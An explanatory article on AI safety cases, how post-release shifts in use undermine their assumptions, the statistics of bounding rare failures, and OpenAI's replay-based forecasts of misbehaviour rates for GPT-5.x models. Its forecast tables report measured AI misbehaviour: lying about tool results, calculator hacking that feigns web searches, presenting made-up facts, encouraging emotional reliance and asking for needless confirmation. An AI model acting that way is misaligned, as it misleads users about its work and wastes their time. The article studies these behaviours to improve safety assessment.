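# Uses discovered after release and what they mean for AI safety cases

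## What a safety case is and what it assumes about use

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that releasing a system in a stated way and setting would be safe enough. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, usually to get permission to build or run something dangerous. Since 2024, AI developers and government researchers have tried to adapt the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as a chat assistant that drafts letters, explains tax forms and writes software. People put these systems to uses that their developers did not foresee, so a safety case written before release may no longer describe how people use the system six months later.

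### Claim, argument and evidence

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an explanatory article by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, lists three things a developer needs to show that a system is safe: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot help a novice break into a bank's network. The evidence might be a set of hacking exercises that the model failed. The argument then has to explain why a model that failed the exercises would also fail against a real bank. This is far from obvious, because a real intruder has more time and can combine the model with other software.

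*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest short account of safety cases for AI. The developer must argue about outcomes, so test results or a checklist of good practice are not enough on their own. A reviewer should presume the system unsafe until persuaded otherwise. The case has a main objective, for instance that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. Smaller claims support the objective, and if they are all true, together they imply it. A reviewer can object that the smaller claims may not be enough to establish the objective, or that the evidence for one of them is weak. The developer normally writes the document, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator then uses it to make a decision.

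Buhl and colleagues add a fourth component to objectives, arguments and evidence, which is the scope, or the range of conditions under which the argument holds. Scope has long been part of the concept. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard on safety cases, which AISI quotes, calls for a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

### From nuclear plants to language models

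The practice developed in Britain, largely in response to accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces it through six industries. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licensing and required operators to produce a safety case. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 led to the same requirement offshore. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, held that a safety case should first assure the operators themselves that they had been thorough, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator. On the railways, the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988 changed how companies assessed risk. The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1994, as privatisation divided the network among many firms.

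In aviation, safety cases are common for ground-based systems such as air traffic services. The rules for certifying aircraft do not require them, but flying still has an extremely low accident rate.

These events reflected a change in how regulators worked. Regulators used to write detailed technical rules, and a company counted as safe if it followed them. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to argue that it has met that goal, using whatever means suit its technology. Industries adopted this approach because making the reasoning explicit seemed sensible, though there was little measured evidence that it prevented accidents. It is attractive for AI because nobody yet knows which detailed rules would make a frontier model safe, and any such rules would soon be out of date.

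In March 2024, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out an early framework for AI. AISI, then named the AI Safety Institute, made safety cases a research programme the same year, and noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written versions of the idea into their policies for more capable models. AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, also produced *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which shows how to argue that a system lacks offensive hacking abilities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the idea spread quickly, and that the International AI Safety Report now takes its definition of a safety case from the two 2024 papers. It also points out that in the older industries a safety case accompanies a system from design to decommissioning, whereas AI researchers have mostly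 written about the moment of release.

Complete safety cases for the most capable systems are still a goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

### Why use enters the argument

A power reactor has one purpose, a fixed site and a trained staff. Its operator must describe how people will run it, but the description is short and changes slowly. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that traditional safety cases depend on well-specified boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Generative AI has none of these, and its risks change with the deployment setting. The claim "this model is safe" has no definite meaning until someone specifies who will use the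 model, for what, and with access to which other systems.

Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as showing that the probability of catastrophe stays below a threshold (0.1% is their example) in a particular deployment setting and during a particular deployment window, the period for which the approval lasts. One of the six steps in their method is to justify the assumptions about that setting. For example, a developer might assume that companies with permission to fine-tune a model (train it further for their own ends) will follow the terms of service. This is a usage assumption, which is an assumption in a safety case, written or unwritten, about who will use the system, for what and how. Unwritten assumptions are more troublesome because a reviewer cannot challenge them.

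Buhl and colleagues say the scope of a safety case should include a specification of the system, the intended form of release, the changes that would call for a new safety case, and any excluded uses, such as medical diagnosis. They add in a footnote that the developer may also have to explain how it will prevent people from using the system for an excluded purpose. The footnote matters because excluding medical diagnosis from the scope narrows what the developer claims but doesn't by itself stop users from asking the system for a diagnosis.

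General-purpose models make this harder because developers release them widely for open-ended use, so their scope tends to be broad. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario one by one. A developer could write safety cases for specific applications only, but this would go against commercial interests and, to a degree, the public interest, since a narrow scope also rules out beneficial uses.

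How much a safety case depends on assumptions about use varies with the kind of argument it makes. Clymer and colleagues distinguish, among others, inability, control and trustworthiness arguments. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server. If that is true, what people ask for hardly matters. A control argument relies on safeguards around the model, and a trustworthiness argument relies on the model continuing to behave well, so both need some assumptions about the conditions that the safeguards or the model will meet. Inability arguments are of little use for ordinary harms, because almost any model that can hold a conversation can give somebody bad medical advice. A developer who wants to argue that this will seldom happen has to make some claim about who asks medical questions and how often.

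### Six ways in which use departs from the assumptions

A usage shift is any difference between the use that the developer assumed before release and the use that people make of the system afterwards. Six kinds cover most of what can happen, and the examples here are invented:

- New purposes: people who signed up for help with essays begin to ask about chest pain.
- New kinds of users: an assistant that the developer tested with office workers becomes popular among thirteen-year-olds.
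- New tools and settings: a clinic connects a chat model to its appointment system and patient records.
- More delegated autonomy: a programmer who used to read every suggested line lets the model edit and run code overnight.
- Much longer interactions: a lonely user keeps one conversation going for weeks, though testers stopped after ten messages.
- Deliberate misuse: a fraudster has the model write thousands of letters in the style of a bank.

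These overlap with what Clymer and colleagues call distribution shift, a difference between the environment in which evaluators test a system and the one in which it operates. In their example, which concerns misuse, the users of a popular system may together put far more effort than evaluators into finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

Each shift weakens a different part of the evidence. New purposes make the test questions unrepresentative. A change of users matters when the new users miss mistakes the old ones would have caught. Tools let a mistake affect more than the conversation. A wrong date is a nuisance in a chat window but may cancel an operation if it is entered in a patient's record. Delegated autonomy removes the person who used to check each step. The shifts also tend to occur together, since someone who hands over a whole task usually supplies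 the tools for it and lets the system run for longer.

Developers are more likely to notice some of these changes than others. A new tool or a new way of access often requires building something, and developers can list such events in a safety case in advance as reasons for a fresh review. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer leaves a margin for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer must write a new safety case. The sketch has no similar margin for a change in what people ask about. Such a change can happen while the model, the safeguards and the terms of access stay the same, and then only observing actual use will reveal it. The same paper does advise developers to keep updating the safety case after release, partly because people may use the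 system in unexpected ways.

### A claim tree for an invented assistant

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer releases a chat assistant to adults, mainly for writing and coding. The developer wants to show that fewer than 3 conversations in 100,000 will contain a seriously harmful answer during the first year. Four smaller claims support this top claim.

- **Writing and coding.** These conversations add at most 1 seriously harmful case per 100,000 conversations.
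  - Evidence: tests on half a million writing and coding tasks.
  - *Usage assumptions:* real requests resemble the test tasks, and users read a draft or try out code before they rely on it.
- **Other subjects.** Conversations about anything else add at most 1 further case per 100,000.
  - Evidence: in tests on general questions, at most 1 answer in 2,000 was seriously harmful; in a pilot with volunteers, other subjects made up 2% of conversations.
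  - *Usage assumptions:* the share stays near 2%, and the questions stay like those in the tests.
- **Long conversations.** Answers do not become more harmful as a conversation goes on.
  - Evidence: tests of conversations of up to 30 messages.
  - *Usage assumption:* hardly anyone goes beyond 30 messages.
- **Misuse.** People who set out to obtain dangerous help add less than 1 further case per 100,000.
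  - Evidence: a red team, a group that the developer pays to attack the system, tried for four weeks and rarely succeeded.
  - *Usage assumption:* real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the red team.

The argument adds the figures for conversations about writing and coding, conversations about other subjects, and attempts at misuse. Every conversation falls into one of these groups, and length makes none of them worse, so the total stays below 3 in 100,000. The figure for other subjects is 2% of conversations times 1 in 2,000, or 1 in 100,000, using the two pieces of evidence.

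Suppose users discover that the assistant explains medical matters clearly, and after six months 15% of all conversations are requests for medical advice. The claim about other subjects then fails. Even if the old error rate of 1 in 2,000 still applies, these conversations now contribute 7.5 cases per 100,000, more than twice the allowance for the whole system, so the top claim loses its support. The old rate may well not apply, because it came from a mixture of questions about recipes, films and train times, which provides little evidence about errors on drug doses. The true rate for medical questions could be higher or lower, and the developer has no data to tell which.

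The safety case also assumed, without saying so, that users would notice errors, and that assumption no longer holds. Writers notice a clumsy paragraph and programmers notice when a program crashes, so they act as a kind of safeguard, but a patient may not notice that a confidently stated dose is wrong. The claim about long conversations looks less secure too, because people with a chronic illness may return to the same conversation for months. The claims about writing and coding and about misuse are unaffected.

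In safety engineering, a "defeater" is a fact or doubt that, if true, breaks a step in a safety case. The growth of medical traffic is a defeater because it leaves the developer without grounds for the claim on which the release depended, even though the model has not changed and every test result is still correct. The assistant's medical advice may be excellent, and better than what many users could otherwise get.

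Bounding behaviour in use means stating, before release, a figure that unwanted behaviour will not exceed, and having good reason for confidence in it. In the invented case, the developer needed to know how often the assistant would fail on each kind of request and how many requests of each kind would arrive. Testing can supply the failure rates, at least for the kinds of request that somebody thought to test. The number of requests of each kind depends on what millions of people decide to do with a system they do not yet have. The central question for safety cases of this kind is whether tests done before release can bound behaviour in use when people have yet to invent some of the uses.

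## What testing can prove about uses that have not been seen

Telephone engineers faced this problem long before chat assistants existed, because how often a telephone system fails depends on which kinds of call its customers make. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) proposed that engineers guide their testing with an operational profile, a list of the kinds of use and each one's share of traffic. Musa (1999) gives the start of such a list for a telephone system: answered voice calls without a pager have a share of 0.18, unanswered ones 0.17 and fax calls 0.15.

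The designers of a telephone system decide which operations it has, so they can list them all before anyone uses it. The list for a general-purpose model can always grow, but the profile is still useful because it separates each operation's failure rate from its share of traffic.

### The misbehaviour rate as a weighted sum

Let p(u) be the share of conversations that belong to a kind of use u. Let r(u) be the misbehaviour rate within that kind, meaning the share of its conversations in which some defined unwanted behaviour occurs. The overall rate R is then a weighted average:

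R = Σ p(u) × r(u), summed over all kinds of use

The table shows an invented assistant with three uses. Its rates are per million conversations and stay the same throughout. Only the shares change.

| Use | Rate r(u) | Share in testing | Adds to R | Share a year later | Adds to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2 | 60% | 1.2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Coding | 10 | 38% | 3.8 | 35% | 3.5 |
| Health | 250 | 2% | 5.0 | 15% | 37.5 |
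| All | | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 42.0 |

The overall rate more than quadruples, from 10 to 42 per million, although the assistant is no worse at any use. In general, when a share d of the traffic moves from use a to use b, R changes by d × (r(b) − r(a)). R therefore barely changes if the two uses have similar rates, and it falls if b is safer than a. A developer who tracked only the total could mistake a change in how people use the model for a change in the model itself, or miss a decline in the model because users had moved towards easier requests.

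Each r(u) is an average over narrower kinds of use. "Health" covers both advice on sleeping better and questions about insulin doses, and the failure rate for health changes if the mix of the two changes. The kinds of use have to be narrow enough that the failure rate is roughly even within each. Engineers working on automated driving use the same decomposition. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for judging machine-learning components, estimates a separate failure probability for each driving situation.

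### A bound when some uses are new

Suppose that after release a share e of the traffic falls in kinds of use that the developer never tested. The sum then splits into two parts. The tested kinds contribute (1 − e) times their average rate, and the new kinds contribute e times theirs. Nobody has measured the average for the new kinds, but it cannot be higher than the rate in the worst of them. Hence

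R ≤ (1 − e) × (tested rate) + e × (worst rate in the new uses)

For example, a developer might measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 in testing, while 1% of conversations involve unseen uses with a rate of up to 1%. The tested uses contribute 0.99 × 0.00001, or 0.99 cases per 100,000 conversations. The unseen uses contribute up to 0.01 × 0.01, or 10 per 100,000. The total could reach about 11 per 100,000, which is eleven times the measured rate, and unseen uses would account for about nine tenths of it.

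Other values give the following upper bounds, in cases per 100,000 conversations, for the same tested rate.

| Unseen share e | Worst new rate 1 in 1,000 | Worst new rate 1 in 100 | Nothing known about the new uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2 | 101 |
| 1% | 2 | 11 | 1,001 |
| 10% | 11 | 101 | 10,001 |

More testing of the old uses does little to improve these figures. Even if the developer proved that the assistant never fails in tested uses, the bound in the worked example would fall only from 11 to 10 per 100,000. To lower it to 2, the developer would have to show that new uses make up no more than 0.1% of traffic, or that the assistant fails in them no more than once in a thousand conversations.

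The worst new rate is also the hardest number to defend, since nobody has tested those uses. A safeguard that works regardless of subject, such as a filter on every answer, gives some reason to believe the rate is below 100%. Without such a reason, the developer has to assume 100%, as in the last column. The formula also assumes that the old uses keep their proportions to one another. If they don't, the developer has to recompute the tested rate with the new shares.

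### What a clean run of tests proves

The failure rate measured in testing is an estimate. For serious harms, developers hope to see no failures, but even if they see none, they need to know how high the true rate could be.

Suppose that n independent tests, drawn at random from real use, produce no failure. If the true rate is R, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − R)ⁿ. The usual convention is to look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

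(1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − R) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small R, ln(1 − R) is very close to −R, so R ≈ 3/n. This result, known as the rule of three, means that after n clean tests the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains what this confidence means. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would have had at most a 5% chance. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what one believed before the tests.

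Medical researchers use the rule because a trial can easily miss a rare reaction. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise trials, warns that "no serious adverse effects were seen" does not show that a treatment is harmless. It advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

If a behaviour never appears in 100,000 tests, the upper bound on its rate is about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the equivalent result that a behaviour with a true rate of roughly 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 conversations.

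If a harm occurs once in ten million uses, 100,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including even one case. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this would take 30 million clean tests. If the assistant has a billion users who each hold one conversation a week, the harm occurs about 100 times a week. At the same confidence level, 100,000 clean tests are compatible with up to 30,000 cases a week. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm, since 30,000 dangerous drug doses would be far worse than 30,000 rude answers.

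The rule also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, points out for age and gender. This is usually bad news for an AI developer, because a subgroup has fewer tests and therefore a higher bound. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 clean tests concerned health, the bound for health is 3 in 2,000, or 150 per 100,000. If health then grew to 15% of traffic, those conversations alone could add more than 22 cases per 100,000 to the total, seven times the bound that the full set of tests seemed to establish. Extra testing works well for a use that the developer has foreseen. With 40,000 clean tests on health, the most those conversations could add would be about 1 case per 100,000.

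### Estimating the share of traffic in unseen uses

The bound for new uses needs a value for e, and a sample of conversations can provide one. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share is

e ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (sample size)

If one conversation is picked at random from the sample, it is new compared with the rest exactly when no other conversation in the sample is of the same kind. The chance of this is the number of kinds seen once divided by the sample size. The next conversation from the same population has nearly the same chance of being new, because it is compared with only one more conversation.

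Suppose volunteers in a pilot hold 100,000 conversations, and the developer sorts them into 3,000 kinds of use, 400 of which appear only once. The estimate of e is then 400/100,000, or 0.4%. With the same tested rate and worst new rate as before, R is at most about 5 per 100,000.

The value of e depends on how finely the developer sorts conversations into kinds. With twenty broad kinds, probably none appears exactly once and e is zero, while counting every conversation as its own kind makes e 100%. A useful kind is narrow enough that a test on one of its conversations is good evidence about the others, and deciding how narrow that is takes judgement.

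A more serious limitation is that the estimate assumes use stays fixed. It covers only uses that already existed among the pilot users but were missed by the sample. A use that people invent five months after release had no share of traffic during the pilot, so no count from the pilot can reflect it. If such inventions come to make up 2% of traffic, the unseen share rises from 0.4% to about 2.4%, and the bound from 5 to about 25 per 100,000. That 2% has to be estimated from something other than the sample, such as experience with earlier products. Use does change in practice, and Sheahan and Carroll found their predictions weakest where it differed most from the conversations they replayed.

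### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

The same arithmetic applies in aviation, where the targets are much stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this target has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. On average, the first failure would take over 1.1 million years to appear in a test of one copy, and 114 years in a test of 10,000 copies running at once. These figures assume that the probability of failure per input is constant, and Butler and Finelli note that the problem is harder if it is not.

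They also examined two ways to avoid the long wait. One is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as engineers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 corrections, but just finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

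The other way is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote on each output and each fails once in a million runs, the vote should fail about three times in a trillion, provided that the programs fail independently. However, Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Checking independence at very low failure rates raises the original problem again. Even if coincident failures were a thousand times more frequent than the independence calculation implies, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal none.

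An AI developer who multiplies the failure rates of separate safeguards assumes that they fail independently. Suppose a model complies with 1 dangerous request in 1,000, and a filter misses 1 dangerous answer in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the combined rate is 1 in a million. But an odd wording that gets past the model may well get past the filter too. If the filter misses a tenth of the cases that get past the model, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000.

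Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as something to hold beliefs about and revises those beliefs as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no information and sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further t hours without failure is

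t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand clean hours support only an even chance of another thousand. If we count conversations instead of hours, 100,000 clean conversations support an even chance that the next 100,000 will be clean, but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the next billion will be.

To do much better, the observer has to start with a strong belief. In one of their examples, an assessor who is prepared to test for only a thousand hours but wants to conclude that the software will probably run for a million essentially has to believe this at the outset. A good record with earlier products helps less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes that is 90%, well short of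 what a claim about catastrophes requires.

They argue that nobody can have good grounds for believing software is extremely reliable until it has been in use for a very long time, though they don't deny that such software exists. They also warn that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that engineers had no way of converting a figure from one environment to another. One solution is to rely less on the software. Guidance for the British nuclear industry at the time did not let anyone assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so plants needed separate protection as well.

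These results apply only partly to chat models. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. In their example, software that handles one input a month, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, needs only about 16 days of testing to reach the aviation target. A developer can run many test conversations in parallel, so running 30 million of them is a large but not unreasonable job. For moderately rare harms, computing time is no longer the obstacle it was for flight software.

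Judging the answers is harder. Looking back after almost twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, but doubts about the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is correct, now set the limit. With chat models, the oracle is often another model. If it detects only 60% of harmful answers, the bound after n clean tests rises from 3/n to 5/n. If it cannot detect a whole type of harm, no number of tests will reveal that type. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, explaining that what an assessor can support depends on the system and the available evidence.

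### Combining tests with prior grounds for confidence

The most developed reply to these limits is conservative Bayesian inference. Strong conclusions still need prior belief, but the method is designed to keep people from assuming more than they can justify. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete probability distribution over all possible failure rates, and hardly anyone can defend one. In the conservative method, the assessor makes only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this level". The assessor then finds the lowest confidence that any distribution fitting that statement would give after the tests.

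The result is simple when there are no failures. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at or below an ambitious level ε. The assessor wants to reach confidence c that it is below a less demanding level p. From the worst-case distribution that Zhao and colleagues derive, the number of clean tests is approximately

n ≈ ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

A method that takes account of an assessor's prior confidence has been applied to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

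For the harm that occurs once in ten million uses, the same formula with 90% prior confidence in a rate below one in a billion gives 7.5 million clean tests instead of 30 million. This reduction is useful but only fourfold, and it requires prior confidence in a rate a hundred times lower than the one the developer wants to show. At 95% prior confidence, the formula gives zero tests because the assessor already has the confidence the tests were meant to provide.

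With weaker prior beliefs, the method requires many more tests than a conventional analysis. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many failure-free tests would support a 99% probability that software handles its next 46 tasks correctly. A conventional analysis that treats all failure rates as equally likely before testing requires 4,602. The conservative version, which uses only partial prior beliefs consistent with that assumption, requires about 39,000 to 47,000. They acknowledge that the prior still strongly influences the answer for the most extreme reliability claims.

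Zhao and colleagues also worked out a case much like a usage shift. A car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a fatality, enough to support the safety claim there, and the company wants to make the same claim for City B. If the assessor is certain that City B is no more dangerous for the car, no further driving is necessary. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million miles without a fatality in City B. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, far more than it needed in City A. Part of the reason is that the assessor has direct grounds for confidence about City A, while confidence about City B depends only on the comparison between the two.

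A new use of a chat model is like City B, and 80% confidence that the model is no more dangerous there than in the uses its developer tested would often be generous. Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence in a driverless car could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car safely to a halt. Some AI products have comparable parts. If the software around a model blocks any payment that a person hasn't approved, engineers can check that restriction much as they would check any other program. Nothing similar limits what the model writes in answer to a question about chest pain, so prior confidence there would have to come from general experience with similar models.

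### When tests and users are not independent

All these calculations treat each use as an independent draw from a stable profile. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give reasons to doubt this even for ordinary control software. Failures cluster when similar inputs arrive one after another, or when the environment grows steadily more stressful, as for an aircraft flying into a storm. They found that an assessor who begins with too little confidence can end up with even less after a long run without failures, because the run may reflect correlated successes rather than a low failure rate. Test sets for chat models have the same problem. If a developer generates 100,000 prompts from 500 templates, and the variants of each template pass or fail together, the effective sample is 500 and the rule of three gives a bound of 0.6% on the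 failure rate.

Poor records make safety even harder to assess. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record that a system failed but not how, so that a false alarm looks the same as a missed hazard. Even assessors who tried to use such logs cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A chat developer who counted needless refusals and harmful answers together would have the same problem.

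Users who look for failures break the assumption that requests are drawn at random from the profile. An attacker tries one request, studies the answer and changes the wording. Even if he learned nothing from the answers and each attempt had a one in a thousand chance of success, he would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. If he then posts the successful prompt online, thousands of people may copy it, so their requests are no longer independent draws, and the failure rate for that prompt may be close to 100%. The failure rate per conversation is therefore a poor measure for deliberate misuse. The effort a capable attacker needs for one success is more informative, and red teams can try to estimate it.

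Well-meaning users adapt too. Someone convinced that a mole is harmless may rephrase the question until the assistant agrees. If it wrongly agrees 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, five wordings produce at least one wrong reassurance in 23% of cases, while testing each question once gives a rate of 5%. People also bring more work of a given kind to an assistant that seems good at it. The shares p(u) then depend on how well the model appears to behave, and when users can't easily spot errors, that differs from how well it actually behaves. Users may also check less as their trust grows, so the same wrong answer would do more harm in the second year than in the first.

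R is a weighted average of the r(u) values, so it cannot exceed the highest r(u), whatever people do with the system. An inability argument tries to bound this maximum directly, so it doesn't require a usage profile. For ordinary mistakes, the maximum is too high for this bound to help much.

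## Predicting behaviour by replaying real conversations

A developer with a popular chat product can estimate from its current users how people will divide their requests among uses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, does this with a method called deployment simulation. Before releasing a model, OpenAI uses the new model to replay past users' conversations and counts how often it misbehaves. In the weighted sum, a replay measures the new model's failure rates r(u) but keeps the old shares p(u), so the forecast can be wrong if people start using the new model differently.

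### How a replay works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, two versions of the model behind ChatGPT. The procedure has five steps.

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, after software has stripped out identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
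3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The team adds any such kinds to its list and freezes the instructions by which another model grades the replies. The share of replies that the grader flags in a category is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, the team applies the same instructions to real GPT-5.4 conversations and compares the two rates.

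The last step makes the forecast checkable. If the forecast is 25 hateful replies per 100,000, the actual rate after release can show that it was wrong. A score of 96% on a set of difficult prompts can't be checked this way, because it doesn't measure how often users will meet a bad answer.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, because the user's recorded next message responded to the original reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating further turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. Still, a single reply can't show how a conversation would develop over weeks if the new model wrote every reply.

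### The forecasts for four releases

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 are from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern the content of replies, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and the other nine concern the model's conduct, mostly forms of dishonesty such as inventing the result of a tool.

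Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler methods. One was to test the new model on Challenging Prompts, a set of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already used this set for launch decisions. The other was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

The replay predicted whether a problem would grow or shrink better than Challenging Prompts, a test set covering nine content categories. Three successive replacements gave 27 changes to predict across those categories, and in 13 of them the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

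These counts somewhat overstate the replay's advantage. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt and the team scored the tie as a wrong prediction. Of the other 10 large changes, the replay predicted 9 correctly and Challenging Prompts 7. Over all 27 changes, including the small ones, the counts were 20 and 16. Also, nine of the 13 large changes came from releases that the team analysed in retrospect.

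The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best evidence because the team registered them before seeing the outcomes. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table gives some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
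|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best prediction is in the first row, where false statements about tools more than tripled and the replay predicted this almost exactly. But it missed a rise of about two and a half times in replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on the assistant. It also forecast a steep fall in calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size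 limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

Overall, the replay did no better than assuming the old rates. The registered measure of accuracy was the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed count. For a forecast rate p and K cases in N replies, it is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and there was no statistically significant evidence that it was more accurate (p = 0.66). Common behaviours dominate this average. The replay's worse scores on made-up facts and calculator hacking outweighed its better score on lying about tools, and the differences in the other 17 categories almost cancelled out. The replay scored better than rate estimates from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues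 say this result should not count as confirmatory because they corrected errors in the inputs after seeing the outcomes, although the corrections made their own method look worse.

Other summaries are more favourable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some behaviours are always hundreds of times more common than others, which last year's rates would also have shown.

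The replay is most useful when a category's rate changes. It came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is partly inevitable, because the old rate is a good forecast for anything that stays the same. However, a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change, so it can't use each method only where it works best. A sharp rise in a replay is a good reason to investigate, but the rise may be an error in the replay.

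### Why some forecasts missed

The forecast for GPT-5.4 came from running it on GPT-5.2's conversations. To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues later ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations too. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / actual = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / actual)

The first factor measures only the effect of the change in what people were saying to the model, since the model and the replay software are the same on both sides. The second measures only the effect of the replay environment, because a perfect replay of a model on its own conversations would reproduce its real rate. The two effects can act in opposite directions and partly cancel.

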